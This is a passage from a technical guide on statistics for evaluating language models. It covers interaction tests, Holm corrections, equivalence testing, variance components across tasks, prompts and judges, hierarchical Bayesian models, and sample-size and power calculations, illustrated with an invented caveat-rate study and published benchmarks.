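The caveat rate rose by 25 points for code and not at all for fiction, but the whole difference comes from one code answer. That is too little evidence to conclude that the prompt works on code but not on fiction, which would be an interaction between setup and category.

To test for an interaction, the evaluator can shuffle the 20 task differences among the categories and count how often the category changes vary at least as much as in the original data. In the invented study, every shuffle does this. The differences add up to three caveats, and the observed pattern, with one caveat in each of three categories and none in the other two, is the most even way to divide three caveats among five categories. So p = 1, and there is no evidence of an interaction.

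Interactions are hard to detect because each category has only part of the data. Take n tasks and let v be the variance of the task differences. The overall effect has a variance of v/n. If the evaluator splits the tasks into two halves, the effect in each half has a variance of

v / (n/2) = 2v/n

The variances of two independent estimates add up when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference between the two effects has a variance of

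2v/n + 2v/n = 4v/n

When the tasks are split into two halves, the standard error of the difference between the setup's effects in each half is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many tasks. If 200 tasks are enough to detect an overall effect of 15 points, it takes about 800 to detect that the effect is 15 points larger in one half than in the other. Detecting a difference of 7.5 points would take about 3,200, because halving a difference quadruples the number of tasks required.

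A common mistake is to test each category separately and compare which results are significant. Suppose a prompt change adds a caveat on 10 of 40 advice tasks and removes one on 2, while on 40 code tasks it adds a caveat on 8 and removes one on 2. McNemar's test gives p = 0.04 for advice and p = 0.11 for code, so only the advice result is significant. But the net increases are 20 and 15 percentage points, and the 5-point difference between them has a standard error of 11 points, so these results are not evidence that the prompt change works better on advice.

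An evaluator may instead want to know whether the setup has an effect in at least one category. Kübler and colleagues propose three tests for this:

- The pooled test combines the changed tasks from all categories and is best when the effect is similar everywhere.
- The largest-drop test takes the category with the strongest evidence of a decline, and uses simulated coin flips to allow for having picked it from several. It is best when only one category is affected.
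- Fisher's method combines the categories' separate p-values and usually performs somewhere in between.

For one compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B, the pooled test gave p = 0.21, but the largest-drop test gave p = 0.014. The strongest evidence of a decline came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where 17 answers became wrong and 4 became right. All three tests detect only declines. An evaluator studying how a prompt changes the number of caveats would need two-sided versions, which detect both increases and decreases. Even then, a pooled test would miss the effect of a prompt that adds caveats to advice and removes as many from summaries.

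### False alarms from many comparisons

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. With ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The number of comparisons grows quickly as models and prompts are added. In Arawjo's example, eight models with five prompts each make 40 combinations and 780 pairs. If none of them really differed, about 39 pairs would still appear significant at the 5% level on average.

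The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's correction is less strict but gives the same protection. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the procedure stops, and that result and all later ones count as not significant. Here is an invented example with five categories:

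| p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.017 | No, stop here |
| 0.040 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | No |
| 0.200 | 0.05 / 1 = 0.050 | No |

Without a correction, four of the five would pass. With Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01, only one would.

Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, ranging from 0.8 to 1.3 points, were not significant after the correction, though each would have passed the 5% threshold if tested alone. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 possible pairs because an evaluator who tests 36 pairs and reports only eight has had 36 chances of a false alarm. The individual answers weren't public, so the test had to be unpaired. A paired test might have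 separated more of the models.

When comparisons share the same tasks, their results are related, so Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary. Arawjo instead recommends Shaffer's method, which uses the logical links between pairs, or Romano-Wolf, which estimates how strongly the results are related and needs at least 30 tasks. If an evaluator names one main comparison before the study and treats all the others as exploratory, the main one needs no correction.

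### Showing that a setup makes little difference

The invented study found no significant difference between the setups, but this doesn't show that the model is consistent. The interval of −9 to 37 points includes both zero and an effect large enough to double the caveat rate. With few enough tasks, almost no comparison will be significant.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found that most published results on compressed models are inconclusive. In about 71% of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same questions, the data could neither detect a difference nor rule out one of more than 2 points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as its original, and none had stated beforehand how large a difference would count as negligible.

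An equivalence test requires the evaluator to choose a margin, such as 10 points, below which a difference would not matter in practice. The evaluator then checks whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall of 10 points or more, using a one-sided test at the 5% level for each. This is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and 10 points. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end leaves out 5%.

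The table applies this test to several invented results, with Bonett-Price intervals:

| Tasks | Gained | Lost | Difference | McNemar p | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 0.375 | −6 to 33 | Undecided |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −11 to 11 | Undecided |
| 200 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | −2 to 4 | Equivalent |
| 200 | 40 | 10 | 15 | under 0.001 | 9 to 20 | Different |
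| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 3 | under 0.001 | 2 to 4 | Different, but equivalent |

The first row is the invented study, which shows neither a difference nor equivalence. The second row shows that with 20 tasks, even a perfect match would narrowly fail the equivalence test. In the last row, the prompt has a real effect, but it is too small to matter under the chosen margin. The 0.79-point accuracy loss that Kübler and colleagues detected is similar, since its 90% interval of about 0.5 to 1.1 points would fit within a 2-point margin.

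*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models solve logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean, using a margin of 10 percentage points set in advance. The benchmark has 2,400 puzzles of the relevant types in each language. Across 12 models, accuracy in English ranged from 2.7 points lower to 5.0 points higher than in Korean, and the two languages met the test for equivalence. But 10 points is a wide margin for the weaker models. One solved 15% of the English puzzles, so its accuracy could have been two thirds lower in Korean and still within the margin. The same problem arises with rare properties. If the share of answers with caveats rose from 2% to 10%, it would increase fivefold but stay within a 10-point margin.

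The same test can compare two setups of one model. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, sets up such a test for temperature zero and the default temperature, using the same items in six languages and a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares one run at temperature zero with the average of three runs at the default, because averaging reduces the chance variation in the default results.

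Even a successful equivalence test shows only that the averages are similar. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, 34 answers changed from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh therefore recommends reporting the share of changed results alongside the difference in averages.

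The share of changed results also needs a control, because some results change even between identical runs. It can't replace the difference in averages. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B that changed almost the same share of results, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first was as accurate as the original, but the second lost 0.79 points of accuracy.

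## Which source of variation matters most: tasks, prompts, judges or repeated runs?

The rates in the invented study could have been different with other tasks, another wording of the cautious prompt, another judge or another run. An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose which of these to vary.

In the studies below, tasks and judges usually contribute most to the uncertainty of an average, and small changes in prompt wording contribute little. But a single unusual prompt can reverse that order, so evaluators should measure each source of variation in their own evaluation before they decide what to spend money on.

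### How a crossed pilot study separates the sources

In a crossed pilot study, the model answers every task under every wording more than once, and every judge scores every answer. With 20 tasks, three wordings, two runs and three judges, the study produces 120 answers and 360 scores. The evaluator can then compare wordings on the same tasks and judges on the same answers.

The method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three co-authors set out in a 1972 book on psychological and educational measurement. A student's exam score depends partly on which questions and graders the student happens to get. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies the theory to AI, treats a test as a sample from all possible questions, graders and occasions.

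A small mixed model for one setup gives each source its own term:

y = μ + T + P + J + TP + TJ + PJ + G + e

Here y is 1 if a judge finds a caveat in an answer and 0 if not. The other terms are:

- μ: the overall rate of caveats.
- T: how far a task's rate lies above or below the overall rate.
- P: how far a wording raises or lowers the rate on all tasks.
- J: how much more or less often a judge reports caveats than the average judge.
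- TP: the extra effect of a wording on a particular task.
- TJ: a judge's tendency to see caveats in answers to a particular task.
- PJ: a judge's reaction to answers written under a particular wording.
- G: the difference between repeated answers to the same task under the same wording.
- e: everything else, including a judge's own inconsistency.

The variance of each term is called its variance component. To estimate the components, software calculates how much the averages for tasks, wordings or judges would differ by chance and attributes only the remaining difference to that source. This requires repeated runs. With one answer per task and wording, it is impossible to tell whether a caveat disappeared because of the wording (TP) or because the model happened to answer differently (G).

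The model is called "mixed" because it can combine random and fixed factors. A factor is random if its levels stand for a larger set, as tasks usually do, and fixed if the claim concerns only the levels in the study. In the invented study, the tasks, wordings and judges would be random, and the choice between the plain and cautious setups would be fixed.

### How averaging shrinks each component

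Averaging divides each variance component by the number of different values in the average. The components in this table are invented. They add up to 1,875 squared percentage points, the variance of a single yes-or-no result at a rate of 25%.

| Source | Component | Divide by the number of |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks (T) | 800 | tasks |
| Wordings (P) | 20 | wordings |
| Judges (J) | 30 | judges |
| Task and wording (TP) | 150 | tasks × wordings |
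| Task and judge (TJ) | 250 | tasks × judges |
| Wording and judge (PJ) | 10 | wordings × judges |
| Repeated answers (G) | 400 | tasks × wordings × runs |
| Remainder (e) | 215 | tasks × wordings × runs × judges |

The variance of the overall rate is the sum of the divided components. With 20 tasks and one wording, judge and run, this variance is 1,815/20 + 60 = 151, so the standard error is 12.3 points. The 60 comes from the wording, the judge and their interaction, so adding tasks or runs does not reduce it.

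Generalizability theory calls such a projection a decision study. Here it compares four ways to use 180 verdicts:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 tasks, one wording, one judge, nine runs | 11.1 points |
| 20 tasks, three wordings, three judges, one run | 8.5 |
| 180 tasks, one wording, one judge, one run | 8.4 |
| 180 tasks, split evenly among three wordings and three judges | 5.3 |

The last design is the most precise because it averages over many tasks, several wordings and several judges. But each task gets only one wording and one judge, so the design separates the sources of variation less well than a crossed pilot does. An evaluator can therefore run a small crossed pilot first, then split the tasks among wordings and judges in the main study.

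Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues tested this kind of rotation on real scores in *CyclicJudge* (2026). Five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and the same five models judged all the answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, differences between judges made up 22% of the variance of a single score. When one judge's scores were averaged over all 80 questions, differences between judges made up 96% of the variance of that average, because averaging divided the other components by 80.

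With five verdicts per question, a single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of simulated evaluations. Rotating the judges reduced this to 20% with the same number of verdicts. Zhu and colleagues treat the five judges as fixed, so the variance due to judges disappears once all five take part equally. If the five were a sample from a larger set of possible judges, a fifth of that variance would remain.

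A judge's general leniency often cancels out when setups or models are compared. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, the five judges differed greatly in how generously they scored, yet four of them ranked the models in the same order. On MT-Bench, however, three different models ranked first, depending on the judge. In the invented study, the effect of the cautious prompt's wording would not cancel out, because the plain setup doesn't contain that wording.

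### Why more tasks can make an interval worse

An interval calculated from one wording and one judge leaves out the 60 in the example above. As the evaluator adds tasks, the interval shrinks toward zero width, but the true standard error for a claim about other wordings and judges does not:

| Tasks | Standard error from tasks alone | True standard error | Coverage of the supposed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
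| 20 | 9.5 points | 12.3 points | 87% |
| 200 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 52% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 19% |

The narrow interval is correct for a claim about that one wording and judge.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Three judges scored every match under five wordings of their instructions, and the target was the average over these 15 combinations. Intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the target reasonably often at 100 matches, but only 78% of the time at 2,000. Intervals that included judge and wording variation contained it at least 95% of the time. They were wider than this test required because they also allowed for judges and wordings outside the study.

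The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks, publishes intervals that count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. These intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The published intervals therefore overstated how precisely the benchmark ranks models, although overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal.

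### Judges on a safety test, tasks on a knowledge test

Messing's main safety example uses AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests. Four models answered 36 requests, and 141 of the answers entered the study. Three judges classified each answer as safe or unsafe under five wordings of their instructions and three temperatures, with eight runs of each combination. This produced 50,760 verdicts at a cost of about $12.

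Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall average. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, and less than 0.5% came from wording. An earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, broke down the variance of single verdicts instead, and disagreement about particular items was the largest component, at 43.9%.

The two results are compatible. Averaging divides the variance from disagreement about particular items by 141 × 3 = 423, but it divides the variance from a judge's general strictness only by 3. If general strictness made up 0.8% of the variance of single verdicts, it would still contribute 2.6 times as much to the variance of the average as disagreement about items, which is the ratio of 43.8 to 16.7. Readers therefore need to know whether a percentage of variance refers to single results or to their average.

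The April version also projected the precision and cost of 360 designs for the safety test:

- Using three judges and three wordings on the 141 items, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.
- Adding two more wordings and eight runs would cut it by only about 3% more, at 120 times the original cost.
- With no increase in cost, using fewer items and more judges would lower it by 9%.

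The April version ranks doubling the number of items as the best single step, which would have reduced the variance by 38.7%, while the later version ranks adding judges first and adding items second. Neither version recommends putting much effort into rewording the judges' instructions for this test.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, is scored with an answer key instead of a judge. In the April analysis of 200 questions and three models, differences between questions made up 43% of the variance of single results. Another 21% came from questions that were harder for some models than for others, 20% from differences between repeated answers, and less than 1% from the average effect of wording. For a fixed budget, the best plan was to use as many questions as possible and add wordings only after all 200 were in use. This plan had about half the error of the usual single-wording evaluation,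 but that gain depends on measuring accuracy on the same 200 questions. Once an evaluation includes all of them, the choice of questions adds no error, and wording is one of the few sources of error left to reduce.

Averaging can also bring verdicts closer to human ones. Nine people and three language models judged which country each of 50 texts about political institutions favored, with the models tested under 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature. Single combinations agreed with the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement, and 73% of the single combinations scored lower than that. The best combination did better, but an evaluator would need human labels to identify it.

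Developers also benefit from unmeasured variation when they submit many versions of a model and publish the best score, as Meta did after privately testing 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. Messing projects that if one judge with one wording replaced the human voters, chance alone would add 41 points to the best of 27 scores on the Arena's rating scale. With three judges and five wordings, it would add 7 points.

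### Why other studies find large prompt effects

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attribute roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models' results to prompts, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, attribute 36% to prompts for one property and 4% for another. These percentages measure different things:

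| Study and property | What the researchers changed | Share due to prompts | Variance they divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, safety verdicts | Judges' instructions | under 0.5% | Overall average |
| Messing, MMLU accuracy | Instructions to the tested model | under 1% | Single results |
| Romanou and colleagues, accuracy | Questions, with typos, padding and paraphrases | about 50% (most open models) | Single results of one model |
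| Haase and colleagues, originality | Requests for ideas, some with new instructions | 36% | Single responses of 12 models |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | The same requests | 4% | Single responses of 12 models |

In the safety study, rewording the judges' instructions had little effect on their judgments. The judges scored the same set of answers throughout, so the result doesn't show how the tested models' behavior depends on prompts.

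Romanou and colleagues count every change between right and wrong on the same question as prompt variance, even if gains and losses cancel out. They ran each version of a question only once, so their figure also includes chance differences between runs, and they call it an upper bound. With the invented components and one judge, this method would count 43% of the variance as prompt variance. Only about 2 points of that would come from wordings that raise or lower the overall rate, and 8 from wordings that affect particular tasks. The other 33 would come from repeated answers and the remainder. Chance probably accounts for a smaller share in the real study, since the models mostly gave one-letter answers and Claude ran at temperature zero.

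The range of prompts tested matters at least as much. *Brittlebench* includes paraphrases, typos, split words, extra quotation marks and added personas. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to individual words lowered Claude's accuracy by 6.5 points, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For Llama-3.1-8B, the worst kind of padding lowered accuracy by 21.6 points, and the worst paraphrase did not lower it at all. But paraphrases lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points. For most of these models, a pilot limited to paraphrases would find small prompt effects, as Messing's did.

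Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Some prompts pushed for originality, for example by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet or that it should avoid generic ideas, and these raised originality scores. Four other prompts changed only the phrasing, format, order or spelling, and their originality scores were about the same as the baseline's. The 36% of variance in originality that prompts accounted for therefore mainly reflects the prompts that asked for more of it. No prompt asked for more ideas, which helps to explain why prompts accounted for only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas.

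Scoring can also create a large prompt effect, as Hua and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions. Messing left out a fifth MMLU wording because it didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before they gave one. If the analysis had included that wording and counted the cut-off answers as wrong, the share of the average's variance related to prompts would have risen to 70%. An evaluator measuring a model's sensitivity to wording should exclude such a prompt or raise the limit on answer length, but might keep it to see how a careless user's prompt would perform.

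### Hierarchical Bayesian models

The additive model above can predict rates below 0% or above 100%. Many evaluators instead model the log-odds of the rate p, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. A generalized linear mixed model adds up the effects on that scale and converts the total back into a rate.

In their report for NIST, Keller and colleagues apply such a statistical model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. When its assumptions hold, it gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages do.

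It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST compares two sets of reasoning problems on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. On problems about logical validity, the reverse was true. Repeated runs would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score.

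Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a Bayesian version and software from the UK AI Security Institute. In its simplest form, for accuracy in several categories, the model is:

correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log( pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ) ) = dⱼ

dⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The number of correct answers in category j depends on the number of questions nⱼ and the category's rate pⱼ. The categories' log-odds dⱼ vary around a common average μ with standard deviation σ. The evaluator states in advance which values of μ and σ are plausible. The same structure can include models, prompts and repeated runs.

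Partial pooling moves each category's estimate toward the categories' shared average, and estimates for categories with few tasks move furthest. A simple version for the invented study uses the earlier estimates of 0.056 for the variance between categories and 0.150 for the variance within them. With four tasks per category, each estimate keeps 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.150/4) = 60% of its distance from the average of 25%. The estimate for advice falls from 75% to 55%, and those for code and fiction rise from 0% to 10%.

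Starting assumptions can outweigh the data in such a small sample. In the first example by Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a difference of 1.8 in log-odds. The starting assumption gave σ a 95% chance of being below 0.2, but the 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers outweighed it. With only four tasks per category, the same assumption would pull all five caveat rates close to 25%, since a change of 0.2 in log-odds raises a rate of 25% only to 29%. An evaluator should therefore repeat a small analysis with other plausible assumptions.

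*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that hierarchical Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. This helps in small studies, but an estimate can also be stable because the starting assumptions keep it from changing much.

*HiBayES* also suggests calling two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unreliable for small sets, because a very wide interval can contain almost any other. An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance avoids the problem.

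### What a small pilot cannot settle

Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three prompt wordings and five runs, or about 450 calls, for one judge at one temperature. In one check, a small pilot led to the same general advice as a study 4.5 times as large. A small pilot can often show that one source of variation is far larger than another, but it can't measure the size of each precisely.

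With only three judges, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between judges runs from about half to six times the estimate. With ten, it still runs from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Both intervals assume that judges' averages follow a bell curve and contain no other error. The same ranges apply to the standard deviation between prompt wordings with three or ten wordings.

A pilot can also miss a real component. Suppose three wordings give average caveat rates of 22%, 25% and 31%, with a variance of 21 squared points. With 20 tasks, three judges and two runs, the other invented components alone would produce a variance of about 23 between the wordings. Because 21 is less than 23, the software would estimate the wording component as zero, although its true value is 20. An estimate of zero from three wordings is therefore not a reason to ignore wording in a large study, where it could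 account for much of the remaining error.

The answer also depends on which judges are used. When Messing left out each of the three safety judges in turn, the share of variation due to disagreement about particular items ranged from 33% to 45%. The scale mattered more. The same data gave 44% in a model of probabilities and 87% in a model of log-odds, because 94% of the verdicts were "safe" and log-odds stretch differences near 0% and 100%.

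Variance components measure disagreement, so they can't detect an error that all judges share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students later learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variance in the errors. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with those of expert observers, and combining several models worsened the match with student learning. When judges share an error like this, adding more of them makes the average more stable but not more accurate. Detecting the error requires an outside standard, such as human labels or measured outcomes.

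## How many tasks are needed before a difference can be trusted?

In the invented study, 20 tasks were too few to distinguish a 15-point rise in caveats from chance. If the cautious prompt really raises the rate from 25% to 40%, the evaluator needs about 85 tasks to have a good chance of detecting the rise when both setups use the same tasks, or about 150 tasks per setup when they use different ones.

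### Power and the smallest detectable difference

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two chatbots, one of which is preferred by 65% of the population. A study of 100 people would find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 would find one only about 30% of the time.

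Researchers usually aim for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The smallest detectable difference is the smallest true difference that such a test has an 80% chance of detecting. It depends on the study's design, so an evaluator can estimate it before collecting answers.

The invented study has very low power. Suppose that on any new task the cautious prompt has a 20% chance of adding a caveat and a 5% chance of removing one, the shares the study observed. The exact McNemar test is significant with at least six gains and no losses, at least eight gains and one loss, or at least ten gains and two losses. The combined probability of these outcomes is about 10%, so a study of this size would miss a real 15-point effect about nine times in ten.

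### Separate tasks for each setup

The sample-size formula follows from the standard error. If each setup answers its own n tasks and the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

An observed difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true difference δ, and 80% of them are larger than δ − 0.84 SE. The power is 80% when that point falls exactly on the threshold:

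δ − 0.84 SE = 1.96 SE, so δ = 2.80 SE

The smallest detectable difference is thus 2.8 standard errors. Inserting the formula for the standard error and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80. For 90% power the factor is 10.51. With a starting rate of 25%, the formula gives these numbers:

| True rise | Tasks per setup, 80% power | Tasks per setup, 90% power |
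|---|---|---|
| 5 points (25% to 30%) | 1,248 | 1,671 |
| 10 points (25% to 35%) | 326 | 437 |
| 15 points (25% to 40%) | 150 | 200 |
| 20 points (25% to 45%) | 86 | 115 |

### The same tasks under both setups

In a paired study, the number of tasks depends on D, the share of tasks whose result changes between the setups. McNemar's test treats gains and losses as equally likely, which gives the difference a standard error of √(D/n). If there is a true difference δ, the standard error is slightly smaller, √((D − δ²)/n). Using the first for the threshold and the second for the scatter gives

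n = ( 1.96 √D + 0.84 √(D − δ²) )² / δ²

In the invented study, five of the 20 tasks changed, so D is 25%. For a 15-point difference, the formula gives (0.980 + 0.401)² / 0.0225 = 85 tasks.

| True difference | Tasks needed if 25% change | Tasks needed if 40% change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 783 | 1,254 |
| 10 points | 194 | 312 |
| 15 points | 85 | 138 |
| 20 points | 47 | 77 |

If two setups had rates of 25% and 40% and their results were unrelated, the outcome would differ on 45% of tasks, and the evaluator would need about 150 tasks, as in the unpaired design. Across 40 comparisons between open models, Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as the paired one.

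An evaluator who knows only the correlation r between the two setups' results can estimate how many tasks a paired comparison needs by multiplying the number per setup for an unpaired comparison by 1 − r. With rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 1,468 × 0.7 = 1,028 tasks. Kotawala warns against applying the same factor to a formula that counts the variance of only one setup, which would give 515. An evaluator can catch this mistake by checking the calculator against the first table.

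These formulas are approximations. In Kotawala's simulations of 500 pairs, designed for 80% power, the exact McNemar test had a median power of 76% and the less strict mid-p version 79%. Reaching 80% with the exact test takes about 10% more tasks.

If the model answers each task several times, Miller gives a more general formula:

n = 7.85 × ( ω² + W₁/K₁ + W₂/K₂ ) / δ²

Here ω² measures how much the true effect varies from task to task, W₁ and W₂ are the variances within a task under each setup, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of answers per task. In Miller's first example, there is no variation within tasks and ω² is 1/9, so detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. In a second example, with 198 questions and W₁ and W₂ both equal to 1/6, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest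 detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, the smallest detectable difference with 20 tasks would be about 42 points with one answer per task and 21 points with unlimited answers.

### Related tasks

When tasks come in groups, the evaluator multiplies the required number of tasks by the design effect, which depends on the group size and the intraclass correlation. In a paired study, the evaluator must use the correlation of the differences between setups, not of the rates under each setup. For example, advice tasks may have similar rates because caveats are common in all of them, but if the cautious prompt has the same effect on advice as on code, subtracting one setup from the other removes this similarity.

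In the invented study, the rates had a within-category correlation of 0.27. The changes between setups varied less across categories than would be expected by chance, so their estimated within-category correlation is zero. Using 0.27 instead would needlessly multiply the required number of tasks by 1.8, although five categories are too few to be sure that the true correlation is zero.

Correcting for similarities among questions can also greatly increase the number needed. The fourth and fifth models in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro ranking were 6.6 points apart, a gap that seemed to take only 432 questions to detect. But one model's advantage was concentrated in certain subjects, and the differences between the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.036 within each subject. With about 860 questions per subject, this correlation raised the number needed for a claim about academic subjects in general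 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

*AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, has 8,387 bias scores, each comparing a judgment with a baseline. The scores come from only 63 items, and scores from the same item have a correlation of 0.066, so together they give about as much information as 870 independent scores.

No matter how many tasks k groups contain, they provide no more information than k/ρ unrelated tasks, where ρ is the correlation between tasks in the same group. If ρ is 0.1, a study that needs the equivalent of 85 unrelated tasks needs at least nine groups.

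A small pilot rarely measures this correlation well, but results from earlier evaluations can help. Qiu used ten other systems' results on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much more a typical system's scores would vary if the tasks came from fewer software projects. The prediction was within 3% of the measured value when the tasks came from two or more projects. On the mathematics templates, pilots with 15 source questions were accurate on average, but individual pilots were off by as much as 16%.

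### Several tests and imperfect detectors

Finding a 15-point effect in each of five categories takes 85 tasks per category, or 425 in total. Dividing the 5% threshold by five to limit false alarms raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.58 and the number of tasks to 127 per category, or 635 in total. Detecting a difference in the effect between categories takes even more tasks, as the earlier comparison of two halves showed.

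The number of tasks needed grows slowly as more tests are corrected for. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 tests roughly doubles it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which examines language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, reports that the smallest effect detectable with 100 paired observations is 0.28 standard deviations. Correcting for comparisons between every pair of 37 models raises that minimum to 0.48. Detecting an effect of 0.28 after that correction would take almost three times as many observations.

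Detector errors also raise the number, because they make a true difference look smaller. If a judge has the same sensitivity and specificity under both setups, the observed difference is the true one multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For a rise from 25% to 40% and separate tasks, the effect is as follows:

| Detector | Observed rise | Tasks per setup |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 15.0 points | 150 |
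| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 12.8 | 209 |
| 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 10.5 | 345 |

More tasks do not help if the judge makes different errors under the two setups, so part of the budget has to go to human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for its test of whether a judge can replace human annotators. On its 20 datasets, judges that passed with 300 items usually also passed with about 100.

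### Rare properties

The earlier formula for a count of zero also gives the number of answers needed to see a rare property at least once. If the property appears in a share θ of answers, the number for a 95% chance is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − θ)

| True rate | Answers needed to see one case with 95% probability | Chance of seeing one case in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 88% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% |
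| 1% | 299 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2% |

The answers have to be independent. Suppose a model always gives dangerous instructions on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. Fifteen answers to each of 20 tasks make 300 answers, but the chance that the 20 tasks include at least one dangerous task is only 18%.

The judge's accuracy matters more for rare properties than for common ones. A judge with 95% specificity would wrongly flag about 15 of 299 answers, so a person has to read every flagged answer. If the judge has 90% sensitivity, the evaluator would need 332 answers instead of 299 for a 95% chance that it catches at least one case.

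Detecting a difference between two low rates takes many more answers than observing a single case. To detect a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power, a study needs 2,316 tasks per setup. Detecting a rise from 25% to 26% takes far more, roughly 29,800 per setup, but one extra caveat in 100 answers may matter much less than a doubled rate of dangerous answers.

### What published studies could detect

Card and colleagues found in 2020 that several standard language tests were too small to reliably detect the improvements researchers claimed on them. The smallest had 147 examples and could reliably detect only improvements of about 5.3 points or more over the best model of the time, while the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points.

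*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used much larger samples to look for details that affect a model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasons. Seven models decided on job, loan and university applications, and each pair of applications differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. The decision changed in 5% to 20% of pairs. With 766 to 2,500 pairs per comparison, the paper found 52 biases of 1.5 to 6 points, averaging 3.4.

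These numbers fit the paired formula. If 20% of decisions change, 1,600 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 3.1 points at the 5% level. But the researchers tested 30 to 190 possible biases per model, and at the stricter threshold of 0.1%, the smallest difference detectable with the same pairs is 4.6 points. Smaller differences are detectable when fewer decisions change.

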